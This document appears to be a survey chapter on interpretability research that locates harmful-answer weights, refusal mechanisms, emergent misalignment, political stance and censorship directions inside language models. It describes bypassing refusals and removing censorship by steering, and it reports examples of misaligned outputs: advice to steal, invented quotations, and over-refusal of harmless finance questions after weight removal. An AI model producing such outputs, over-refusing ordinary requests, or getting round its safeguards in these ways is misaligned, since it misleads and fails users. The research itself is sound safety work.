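The search starts from 412 harmful requests in a public collection called AdvBench, which each model answered after the researchers had disabled its refusals. For every answer they calculated the loss, $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$, which is higher the less likely the model is to give that answer. The score of a weight $w$ is the weight times the gradient of the loss, averaged over the answers:

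$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss changes by roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx -w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -I(w)$$

A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.5 has a score of −0.1. Zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10 percent less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore help produce harmful answers, and weights with positive scores make them less likely. An earlier version of the method ignored the sign and so mixed the two kinds. The sign convention is arbitrary. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a similar search for weights behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but uses a positive score to mark a weight to remove.

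One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all weights. The scores are only estimates, because they are exact only if the gradient stays the same as a weight goes to zero and every other weight stays in place. But Orgad and colleagues remove thousands of weights together, so the evidence has to come from how the model behaves afterwards.

Many weights that help with harmful answers help with any fluent answer. To spare these, the researchers also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions with harmless answers, this time ignoring the sign, since a large effect in either direction suggests that a weight matters. If $H_q$ is the share $q$ of weights that help most with harmful answers, and $B_p$ is the share $p$ that matter most for harmless ones, they removed

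$$H_q \setminus B_p$$

that is, the weights in the first set but not in the second. In Llama 3.1 8B they protected 17.5 times as many weights as they considered for removal, and in two Qwen2.5 models ten times as many. They chose $p$ and $q$ by trial on a further 100 AdvBench requests, looking for a low harmfulness score with as little loss of accuracy on trivia questions as possible.

### What happens without these weights

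The removed weights make up about 0.0005 percent of a model. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is around 40,000.

Orgad and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives a high score, up to 1, only if an answer complies with the request and contains specific, usable information. With refusals bypassed, removing the weights lowered the score on AdvBench requests from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 14B. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by four percentage points in both models, and perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1 in Llama and from 5.2 to 5.6 in Qwen. In five other kinds of test where safeguards were weakened or circumvented, the score fell by between 32 and more than 99 percent.

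The hardest test used requests from a different collection and combined two ways of defeating refusals. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and Qwen2.5 32B still scored 0.46 without its selected weights, so some models evidently keep much of their ability to give harmful answers.

Some of the reduction came from incoherent answers. The altered models sometimes repeated a single letter or a fragment of a refusal when pressed to answer a harmful request. In Qwen2.5 14B, the coherence of answers to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherence hardly changed on trivia questions, so the breakdown was largely confined to harmful subjects.

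Orgad and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the choice of weights mattered. First, they removed random weights, matched to the selected ones in number and size within every weight matrix. This changed neither the harmfulness of the answers nor the models' general abilities. This control is easy to pass, because removing 40,000 random weights out of 8 billion rarely has any noticeable effect. Second, they kept the selected weights and removed the next ones in the ranking. This reduced harmful answers, but consistently less than removing the top weights did, and the gap was wider in the Qwen models than in Llama. The weights' influence therefore seems to decline gradually down the ranking, without a clear point where the region ends.

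The selected weights affected more than one kind of harm. The researchers repeated the search with requests from a single category, such as malware, excluding every example that also belonged to a second category, such as hate speech. They then tested the model only on the second category. Harmful answers fell substantially for every pair of categories they tried. Weights found from different harm categories also overlapped much more with each other than with weights found from trivia questions.

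To test whether the method would isolate any ability it was applied to, they tried it on factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions. It failed, because harmful answers declined roughly in step with accuracy on the questions. Some of this asymmetry is expected, since useful harmful answers depend on facts but trivia answers don't depend on harmful content. Testing another specialised skill, such as writing verse, would better show whether harmful answers are unusually easy to isolate.

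### Producing harm, recognising it and refusing

A model without these weights can still tell that a request is harmful and explain why. Orgad and colleagues measured these abilities separately:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: before | After | Qwen2.5 14B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
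| Harmless requests recognised | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals when asked to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The first four rows come from tests in which the researchers bypassed refusals. The models kept most of their ability to recognise and explain harm, which fits the separation Palit and colleagues found between the features a toxicity probe uses and those used to predict the next word. The paper calls the losses minimal, but this understates them, because Llama now misclassified about a third of harmless requests as harmful. The remaining abilities would also be hard to use in ordinary conditions, since the models refused almost every request to explain why something is harmful.

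The refusals spread to harmless subjects. On ordinary questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. Qwen2.5 14B refused only 1.4 percent of them but began 73 percent of its replies with an apology. This side effect, which did not show up on the standard benchmarks, suggests that the selected weights are tied to subjects the model has learned to refuse, and perhaps less to harm itself.

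Orgad and colleagues also removed weights that support refusal. Llama's refusals fell from 85 to 6 percent, and it gave harmful answers even when prompts made no attempt to get around its safeguards. They describe producing harmful answers and refusing to as doubly dissociated, because removing the weights for one leaves the other intact. However, they took the refusal weights from the opposite end of the same ranking, choosing those with the most positive scores on harmful answers. The opposite effects therefore result partly from how they chose the two sets.

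An older method, which scores weights on refusals directly, removed about 2,600 times as many weights and had broadly similar effects. In Llama, the two sets of refusal weights overlapped by only 0.02 percent, so removing almost entirely different weights can suppress the same behaviour.

The separation between producing and understanding harm is also weaker when the weights for understanding are the ones removed. When the researchers removed the weights that Llama needs to explain harm, the score for its harmful answers also fell, to 0.03, and the answers became mostly incoherent. In Qwen2.5 14B, the same operation made answers more harmful, raising the score from 0.17 to 0.51. The researchers found no way to remove Llama's ability to recognise harmful requests without also damaging its factual accuracy and its language.

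Since knowledge of harmful subjects remains in the model, further training can restore much of the behaviour. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored it. Some of the new answers resembled harmful answers but had no useful content, and a second model judged them less useful to a malicious user than answers from unaltered models given the same training.

### The effect of training and model size

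Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, is what concentrates harmful production in few weights. They compared models before and after such training, removing different numbers of weights from each. The table shows the largest fall in harmfulness that cost no more than ten percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions:

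| Model and stage of training | With refusals bypassed | With refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 57% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before | 97% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after | 96% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 18% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B, after training to follow instructions | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 47% | Not tested |
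| OLMo 3 7B, after training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

These are best cases, chosen from many settings and measured on requests from the collection used in the search.

Mistral-7B and the first trained version of OLMo look highly separable until their refusals are disabled. Removing weights from them seems mainly to have strengthened refusal. Mistral had no explicit safety training. After DPO, removing weights could eliminate OLMo's ability to write harmful answers, rather than just make it refuse, with moderate side effects. It is unclear whether DPO caused this or whether OLMo had simply had more training by then, and Orgad and colleagues call for a more controlled comparison. Qwen2.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it was just as separable before alignment training. Orgad and colleagues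 note that this early version already refused many requests, and suspect that its original training text included examples of refusal.

If DPO does concentrate harmful production, it probably does so through small changes in many places, as in Lee and colleagues' study of toxicity.

How well harmful answers could be separated from general ability also depended on model size. In Qwen2.5, separation failed with 1.5 billion parameters, was possible but had significant drawbacks with 7 billion, and worked best with 14 and 32 billion. This trend comes from only one model family and doesn't clearly continue beyond 14 billion parameters, since the 32-billion model did slightly worse than the 14-billion one in the tests with refusals disabled.

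### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If different kinds of harmful answers depend on the same weights, training that strengthens those weights for one kind could make the others more likely too, which would explain the effect.

Orgad and colleagues tested this idea with three sets of 6,000 examples, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. For each set they

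1. fine-tuned a model on 5,000 of the examples and had it answer the other 1,000 prompts;
2. used those answers to score the weights, and removed the selected ones from the original model;
3. fine-tuned this altered model on the same 5,000 examples.

They then asked open-ended questions and counted answers as emergent misalignment only if they were misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training examples. One model trained on bad medical advice suggested that a woman who was fed up with her husband should steal from him, while the version with the weights removed suggested couples therapy.

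Removing the weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and weights found with one kind of advice usually worked about as well for another. Removing random weights of matching size had no effect. The altered models still learned the narrow behaviour, giving bad medical advice about as readily as models with all their weights, but they were much less likely to generalise from it. Removing the weights sometimes harmed other abilities, most clearly in Qwen2.5 14B, which became considerably worse at programming without the weights found with extreme sports advice.

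The weights for different kinds of advice overlapped more with each other than with weights for trivia. Overlap alone does not show that the shared weights have the same function in each case, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) raises the same caution about shared attention heads. Removal also worked across subjects, which is better evidence of a common function.

Another result is evidence against a single mechanism for all harm. When the researchers removed the weights for answering harmful requests and then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. If both behaviours depended on the same weights, it should have fallen consistently. Orgad and colleagues accept that the two behaviours seem distinct, so the word "unified" in their title describes each behaviour separately better than it describes both together.

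Intervening before or during fine-tuning may prevent misalignment that later changes fail to remove. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing certain directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency.

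### Whether scattered weights are a region

The weights are few but scattered. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward blocks. If the 40,000 weights were spread evenly, each matrix would contain about 180 of them among millions of others.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether removing only the selected weights within a short run of neighbouring layers would have the same effect as removing all the selected weights. For refusal, a run of five to seven layers, or 11 to 16 percent of each model's layers, reproduced the full effect. For harmful answers, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and the best run of eight had almost no effect. In the two Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough.

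The weights therefore form a "region" only in the loose sense of a selected group. Refusal can be roughly located in the order of layers, whereas the production of harmful answers seems to involve much of the model and to be sensitive to damage at many points. The experiments show that the weights are necessary for at least much of the behaviour, but not that they are sufficient. Such a small set could hardly produce an answer on its own, and what each weight contributes is unknown.

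The spread over layers also conflicts with *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026), which concludes that harmful answers arise in late layers, mainly in feed-forward blocks, and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts as a gate. In Llama, by contrast, removing the selected weights from the second half of the layers had no effect, while removing those from the first half achieved most of the reduction. Both results could hold if the late neurons act on a signal computed in earlier layers. Ganguli and Moraffah describe the early layers as detecting whether a prompt is harmful.

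### Searches that found no separate safety weights

The instability that Li and colleagues found across ten datasets does not necessarily contradict these results, even though one of the methods they tested uses nearly the same score. They looked for weights that support refusal, and their version of the score ignores the sign. They also set a different standard, under which a safety region must affect safety, leave other abilities alone, and come out the same whichever harmful examples a researcher uses. Orgad and colleagues provide good evidence on the first two conditions. On the third, they show that weights from one category reduce harm in another, which is possible even if each search selects largely different weights. When Li and colleagues used one kind of harm per dataset, regions from similar kinds overlapped more, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 between dataset similarity and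 region overlap. Running the signed search on the same ten datasets would show whether weights for producing harm are more stable.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions instead of single weights. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version and took the main directions of the difference, $U_k$, as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems mixed with 20 percent harmful examples. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy in mathematics from 74 to 81 percent and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. If $\Delta$ is the change in weights from this fine-tuning, they removed the part of it that lay in the subspace:

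$$\Delta' = (I - U_k U_k^\top)\,\Delta$$

Harmfulness fell, but the gain in mathematics also shrank. Removing the safety subspace lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. Any training, whether it teaches mathematics or harm, seems to have a strong effect along the main directions of alignment. The result was similar across five Llama and Qwen models.

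This is strong evidence against one way of isolating safety, but the findings of Orgad and colleagues could still hold. The main directions of a weight change reflect its largest overall patterns, and a few thousand scattered weights could matter a great deal without showing up in them. Also, one study concerns what alignment adds to a model, while the other concerns an ability that remains after alignment.

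A theoretical result suggests that no method will perfectly separate harmful concepts from useful abilities in general. In *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that harmful concepts can be erased from a model's activations without harming useful abilities when the concepts are linear, but not in the general non-linear case. They made erasure more effective by training models to identify unsafe content explicitly before answering, which simplified the boundary between harmful and harmless activations.

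## Political content: locating stance and topic

People largely agree on whether a sentence is an insult or a recipe for malware, but they agree much less on what is left-wing, right-wing or neutral. Researchers who search a model for political content first have to decide what counts as each, and their findings depend on that decision.

### Measuring a model's stance

Political views vary along several axes. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions France's National Front, a party usually described as far right but which supports left-leaning economic policies. A single left–right score would average these positions and describe neither.

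Political stance also has no obvious neutral point. A toxicity score near zero means a text is harmless, but a stance score of zero can mean that a model declines to answer, presents both sides, or gives left-wing and right-wing answers equally often. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, describe bias that such a score would miss. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when they asked for one, but when they asked for the same about Islam, it declined to attack the religion and offered a narrower critique of certain laws and movements. Neither answer states a political opinion, and readers can see the asymmetry only by comparing the two.

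Another language model usually does the scoring. Phan and colleagues note that these judges differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, although the ranking of the tested models stayed the same across judges. Results also depend on the choice of questions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), 42 models voted on 1,221 bills as members of the US House of Representatives, and they covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. By contrast, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, found that larger models consistently shift towards the libertarian left, with considerable differences between languages and model families.

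### General and topic-specific neurons

Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning answers about one topic, such as race, also moves its answers on other topics to the right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that cause this in two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 6,000 questions on crime, economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For every topic, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones.

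Both copies then processed the same texts. If $a^{\text{left}}_{i,j}$ and $a^{\text{right}}_{i,j}$ are the activations of neuron $i$ in the two copies at response token $j$, the neuron's score for topic $t$ is the root mean square difference over all $N$ response tokens:

$$S_i^{t} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a^{\text{right}}_{i,j} - a^{\text{left}}_{i,j}\right)^2}$$

If the activations differ by 0.3 on one token and by −0.4 on another, the score is about 0.35. Squaring removes the sign, so the score measures how far the copies differ at this neuron, regardless of which one is more active.

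Zhang and colleagues call the method Political Neuron Localization through Activation Contrasting, or PNLAC. It selects the 5 percent of neurons with the highest scores for each topic. If $\mathcal{N}_t$ is this set, the general political neurons are those in all six sets, and the topic-specific neurons are the rest of each set:

$$\mathcal{G} = \bigcap_{t=1}^{6} \mathcal{N}_t, \qquad \mathcal{S}_t = \mathcal{N}_t \setminus \mathcal{G}$$

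About 4.35 percent of all neurons were classified as general and 0.65 percent as topic-specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is roughly 20,000 general neurons and 3,000 for each topic, most of them in the last layers.

The two percentages add up to 5 because of the cut-off, so they can't support the paper's conclusion that political neurons make up roughly 5 percent of a model. The split between them is more informative, since it means that 87 percent of the neurons selected for one topic were selected for all six. Chance can't explain so much overlap, but politics is only one possible explanation. The score isn't adjusted for a neuron's normal range, so neurons with large activations are more likely to be selected for every topic. Differences that arise in early layers also accumulate in the residual stream, which may be why so many of the selected neurons are in the last layers. A useful comparison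 would be to fine-tune two copies of the model on a non-political difference, such as formal versus casual answers, and count how many of the same neurons are selected.

The term "topic-specific" is also too strong. A neuron that is in the top 5 percent for crime, economy, gender, immigration and race, but not for science, counts as specific to each of the first five. Neurons that belong to one topic alone would be

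$$\mathcal{N}_t \setminus \bigcup_{u \neq t} \mathcal{N}_u$$

which is a smaller set unless none of the leftover neurons are shared. If none are, the six topic-specific sets cover 3.9 percent of the model's neurons between them. If five topics share every one of them, the sets cover only 0.78 percent and no neuron is specific to anything. The reported 0.65 percent per topic is compatible with both extremes.

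### Patching and freezing the political neurons

To test whether these neurons affect stance, Zhang and colleagues patched the neurons' activations from a right-leaning copy into the original model while it answered 100 questions per topic. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1), and the average was the model's stance score. Before patching, the four models leaned left on every topic, except that Llama 3.2 3B leaned slightly right on crime. Llama 3.1 8B's scores ranged from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy.

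In all four models, patching the general neurons moved answers to the political right across topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic clearly moved answers on that topic and slightly moved answers on the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to overlap between the topics in the data.

The measure has no neutral category, because the evaluator must choose between two labels. The model is also prompted to write from a leaning perspective and to make sure an evaluator can infer it. A shift from −0.4 to 0 could therefore mean that more answers are now right-wing, or that many answers now show no clear leaning and the evaluator is guessing.

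Zhang and colleagues patched the neurons that differed most between the left-leaning and right-leaning copies, so some movement to the right is unsurprising. They don't describe a patching test with random neurons.

They did use random neurons as a control in their second experiment. Their method InhibitFT fine-tunes a model on right-leaning answers about one topic while keeping the weights of the general neurons frozen. They measured spill-over as the root mean square shift in stance on the other five topics. Averaged over the six training topics, their results are:

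| Model | Spill-over, ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 35% |

The paper reports an average reduction in spill-over of about 20 percent in each model. In three of them, this figure matches an absolute drop of 0.2 on the stance scale, and the relative reduction is larger, at 33 to 38 percent. In Llama 3.2 3B, the absolute drop is 0.15. The effect varies by topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing halved the spill-over from training on crime, from 0.85 to 0.43, but hardly changed the spill-over from training on science, from 0.55 to 0.51. According to the paper, the models still learned the new stance on the topic they were trained on.

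Freezing random neurons made almost no difference, so the choice of neurons matters. But unless the random neurons came from the same, mostly late, layers as the political ones, freezing late-layer neurons in general might have the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tried cut-offs between 2.5 and 25 percent, and spill-over rose again at the looser ones. After training on crime, Llama 3.1 8B had a spill-over of 0.43 at 5 percent and 0.70 at 25 percent. The researchers attribute the rise to a loose cut-off separating the two kinds of neuron less precisely. But a looser cut-off still freezes all the neurons that a stricter one would, plus others, so spill-over should have stayed low. Perhaps the remaining neurons have to change more to fit the training examples, which would mean that spill-over can also occur through neurons that aren't frozen.

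PNLAC compares only fine-tuned copies of a model, so it finds where fine-tuning changed the activations. The models already leaned left before fine-tuning, and that original stance may arise somewhere else. The neurons PNLAC finds may explain little of it, just as the toxic neurons that became less active under DPO explained little of the drop in toxicity. Removing the general neurons from an unaltered model would test whether its left-leaning answers depend on them.

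### Attention heads and a partisan direction

Other researchers have looked for political perspective without fine-tuning the model. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B to write statements as each of the 552 people in their data on the 116th US Congress, including the president. For each attention head, they trained a probe to predict the person's DW-NOMINATE score, which uses votes to place politicians between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative).

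The best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the scores of lawmakers held back from training. When the scores were shuffled, the correlation was about 0.15. The most predictive heads were mainly in the middle layers, roughly layers 10 to 20 of 32.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the parties are so far apart. If their scores do not overlap and one party has a share $p$ of the seats, a probe that gives all Democrats one value and all Republicans another has a rank correlation of

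$$\sqrt{3\,p\,(1-p)}$$

which is 0.87 for parties of equal size. If the probe's predictions also varied at random within each party, the figure would be 0.75. Most of the result could thus come from the model knowing which party a politician belongs to. Correlations within each party would show whether the heads also distinguish moderates from radicals.

Without retraining, the lawmaker probes on the 32 best heads also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The prompt again named the source, so the model could have drawn on the outlet's reputation.

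Kim and colleagues then shifted the best heads along the probes' directions while the models wrote about nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of the 1,134 resulting essays. Its ratings of a sample had agreed closely with those of a politically balanced group of ten people. The correlation between the strength of the shift and the slant of the essay was 0.61 in Llama 2 and a little under 0.4 in the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. Shifts stronger than those in the main test made the text incoherent, and shifting heads between the middle and the last layers had almost no effect.

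Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time and labeled each with its author's party. A probe on the residual stream at layer 18 separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of about 0.94. When asked for the author's party, the model answered correctly 64.4 percent of the time. The model therefore holds more partisan information than its answers show, though AUROC and accuracy aren't directly comparable.

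Tam chose layer 18 because the signal was stable there and a change could still affect later layers. Partisanship is not confined to that layer, since the probe's AUROC had already passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed at least that high through the final layer.

Party labels also mix stance with topic. Among the sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to the separation, one responded to Democrats' tweets about voting rights and another to Republican attacks on the administration over the tax service, immigration and energy. Any opposition party attacks the administration, so the second feature might respond to Democrats' tweets instead under a Republican president.

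Tam tested the direction on 150 contested prompts, and the paper's examples show that control can be uneven. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise when steered to the left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered to the right. It opposed repealing Obamacare when steered in either direction. When steered to the right on adding seats to the Supreme Court, it argued that a larger court would be constitutional, which is the usual position of the left. In several answers, the model invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians or experts on the appropriate side.

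Removing the direction did not make the model neutral either. Its completion about Medicare for All became critical of the policy, while some other completions kept a left-leaning framing. Tam suggests that several directions may represent partisanship, or that later layers may restore it, and says that removing the direction weakens partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality. Steering also affected responses to prompts with no explicit politics. Asked for good places to live in the United States, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Des Moines when steered right.

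### Four axes instead of one

Hu and colleagues split left and right into four pairs of concepts: equality and market for the economy, globe and nation for diplomacy, liberty and authority for civil matters, and progress and tradition for society. They wrote roughly 10,000 statements on 17 topics and used three methods to find a direction for each pair in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

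The directions can be confounded. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the correlation had fallen to −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that their framework disentangles the concepts in deeper layers, but they applied the same method at both depths, so the change must come from the model's own processing. The early correlation may not be political. They found both directions by taking the main axis of variation in the activations, and at early layers left-wing and right-wing statements almost overlap, so the main axis there could easily reflect phrasing or some other feature common to all the statements.

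The stronger argument for separate axes is that probes for each of the four axes kept their accuracy on new data from two public political questionnaires, while a single left–right probe became less accurate. A search with only one axis may therefore find a region that works on the texts used to find it but fails on others.

Hu and colleagues also steered Mistral-7B with these directions, but the usable range was narrow. At a strength of 1.5 towards the market side, its answer on inherited wealth was favourable but mixed. At 2 it was enthusiastic, and at 2.5 it degenerated into strings such as "fully support agree agree". In another test, they prompted the model about higher taxes on the rich and read its provisional next word after each layer. When they steered it to the right, the leading candidate was "negative" until the last two layers, where it changed to "subject", probably the start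 of a reply that the question is subjective. Steering can therefore shift a model's internal stance without the shift appearing in its answer, because later layers can suppress it.

### Political frames

Some political content is more abstract than a position on an issue. The linguist George Lakoff has argued that people view the nation as a family, and that their politics depends on whether they think of authority as a strict father or a nurturing parent. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, searched for these two frames in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

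The first experiment used causal tracing. The prompt named either the strict father or the nurturing parent frame and asked how it responds to misbehaviour. The model answered "punishment" for the strict father and "empathy" for the nurturing parent. When noise obscured the frame's name, restoring the original activations recovered the answer at two places: the last token of the name in early layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers. Studies of factual recall had found the same pattern, so it may not be specific to frames.

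Asghari and Nenno then trained probes at layer 17 to recognise stories that evoke a frame without naming it. A probe using only one of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.81 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturing parent on held-out texts. But there were only about 39 texts per group, so each score was computed on around 16 texts. With so few training examples, the best of 4,096 irrelevant coordinates could reach an AUROC of about 0.77 by luck.

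The probe may also use vocabulary as a shortcut, as the researchers acknowledge. They removed the words "strict" and "nurturing", but every strict-father text still mentioned a father and many mentioned discipline. They did not alter the coordinates to see whether the stories changed, so the study shows at most that the frames are readable.

### Steering features for social bias

The best-known test of side effects is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which used Claude 3 Sonnet, now several generations old. The researchers strengthened or weakened each of 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias or political ideology, and ran every test on every feature. Steering factors between −5 and 5 left general knowledge mostly intact, while stronger ones damaged it.

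The features often had the expected effect. Raising the factor from −5 to 5 for a feature that responds to anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. A feature for left-wing ideologies lowered that share by 47 points. But the features also affected answers on other subjects. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent.

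Steering with a feature labelled as political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent, which counts as neutral on that test, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. The two most useful features, one for impartiality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The researchers chose all the features by the texts that activate them, and concluded that those texts do not reliably predict how a feature affects the output. In a small comparison, ordinary prompting had side effects similar to those of steering.

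Later work found the same kind of problem with other methods. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical answers in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, which doesn't show up in an aggregate bias score. *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls such cases "entanglement", meaning that changing one safety-related behaviour also changes others.

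### Political censorship

Some Chinese models avoid or distort topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Censorship is easier to study than ordinary political stance because the sensitive topics and the relevant facts are known. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined nine models from five companies, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, using 24 sensitive prompts and 24 matched ones.

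Probes separated the two groups perfectly at every layer tested, but they did as well on food and technology, and even on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples and thousands of dimensions, a probe can fit any division of the data. Frank therefore trained the probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was still between 94 and 100 percent in eight models, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity as a general concept.

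Frank then tried to remove the censorship by subtracting $\alpha$ times each activation vector's component along the direction that separated sensitive prompts from others. In three of four models, this produced accurate answers to most of the sensitive questions. The fourth often described the wrong historical events, perhaps because the direction also carried factual knowledge. As a control, Frank changed activations along directions for sentiment or formality, or along random directions.

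Frank calls this ablation, but it removes the direction only if $\alpha = 1$. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at $\alpha = 2$ and disappeared at $\alpha = 8$, where the component along the direction is minus seven times its original value, which steers the model strongly the opposite way. This shows that the direction gives some control over censorship, but not that censorship depends on it.

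Directions from one model did not work in another. Frank interprets this as evidence that companies build censorship differently, but Sweeney's results on coordinates suggest that a direction copied between separately trained models would fail anyway. Comparing directions within a model is more informative. In models from three of the companies, the directions for political sensitivity and for refusing harmful requests were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05. In a fourth company's model, they were closely aligned in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.93.

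In the follow-up *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for the attention heads that turn recognition of a sensitive request into a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate was head 17 of layer 17. Swapping its activation between sensitive and matched prompts changed the model's preference for the matched answer by about 1 percent of the original gap. The effect was small but far above chance, and it was the clearest among the ten heads tested this way. Removing the head weakened the contributions of five of six later heads that promote refusal. Frank found similar arrangements in Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B.

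A ranking by direct contribution to the output would have missed the Qwen head, which came 292nd out of 1,152. But finding such a head doesn't give control over refusals. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 test prompts both before and after its corresponding head was removed. Intervening on 26 heads across several layers lowered the number of refusals to 18. In Gemma, intervening on all the selected groups of heads prevented only one refusal in 30.

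Refusals are also a shrinking part of censorship. Frank's earlier study found that in one model family, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations, while answers increasingly repeated the government's account. The newest of these models therefore have no such refusals to trace to particular heads. Researchers could score the answers instead, but the results would again depend on the judge, because AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

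## Deciding where to intervene

In GPT-2 XL, editing random layers reduced toxicity more than editing the layers that causal tracing had picked out. Results like this cast doubt on using a concept's location to decide where to edit, and on treating a successful edit as evidence of the location. Finding a concept and choosing where to edit need separate tests, because a trace may find a real location that is a poor place to edit, and an edit may work in a place that previously had nothing to do with the concept.

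### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the first assumption on facts, which are easier to score than toxicity. Editing methods such as ROME and its successor MEMIT change feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers because causal tracing had found the strongest average effects in early layers. Hase and colleagues checked whether this link between tracing results and the choice of layers to edit also holds for individual facts.

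They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They ran causal tracing on each fact, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the recovery at each layer as its tracing effect. They then used ROME, which makes a small change to one weight matrix, to replace the fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried the edit at nine different layers. If the probability of the false answer rises from $p$ to $p'$, the edit's success is

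$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

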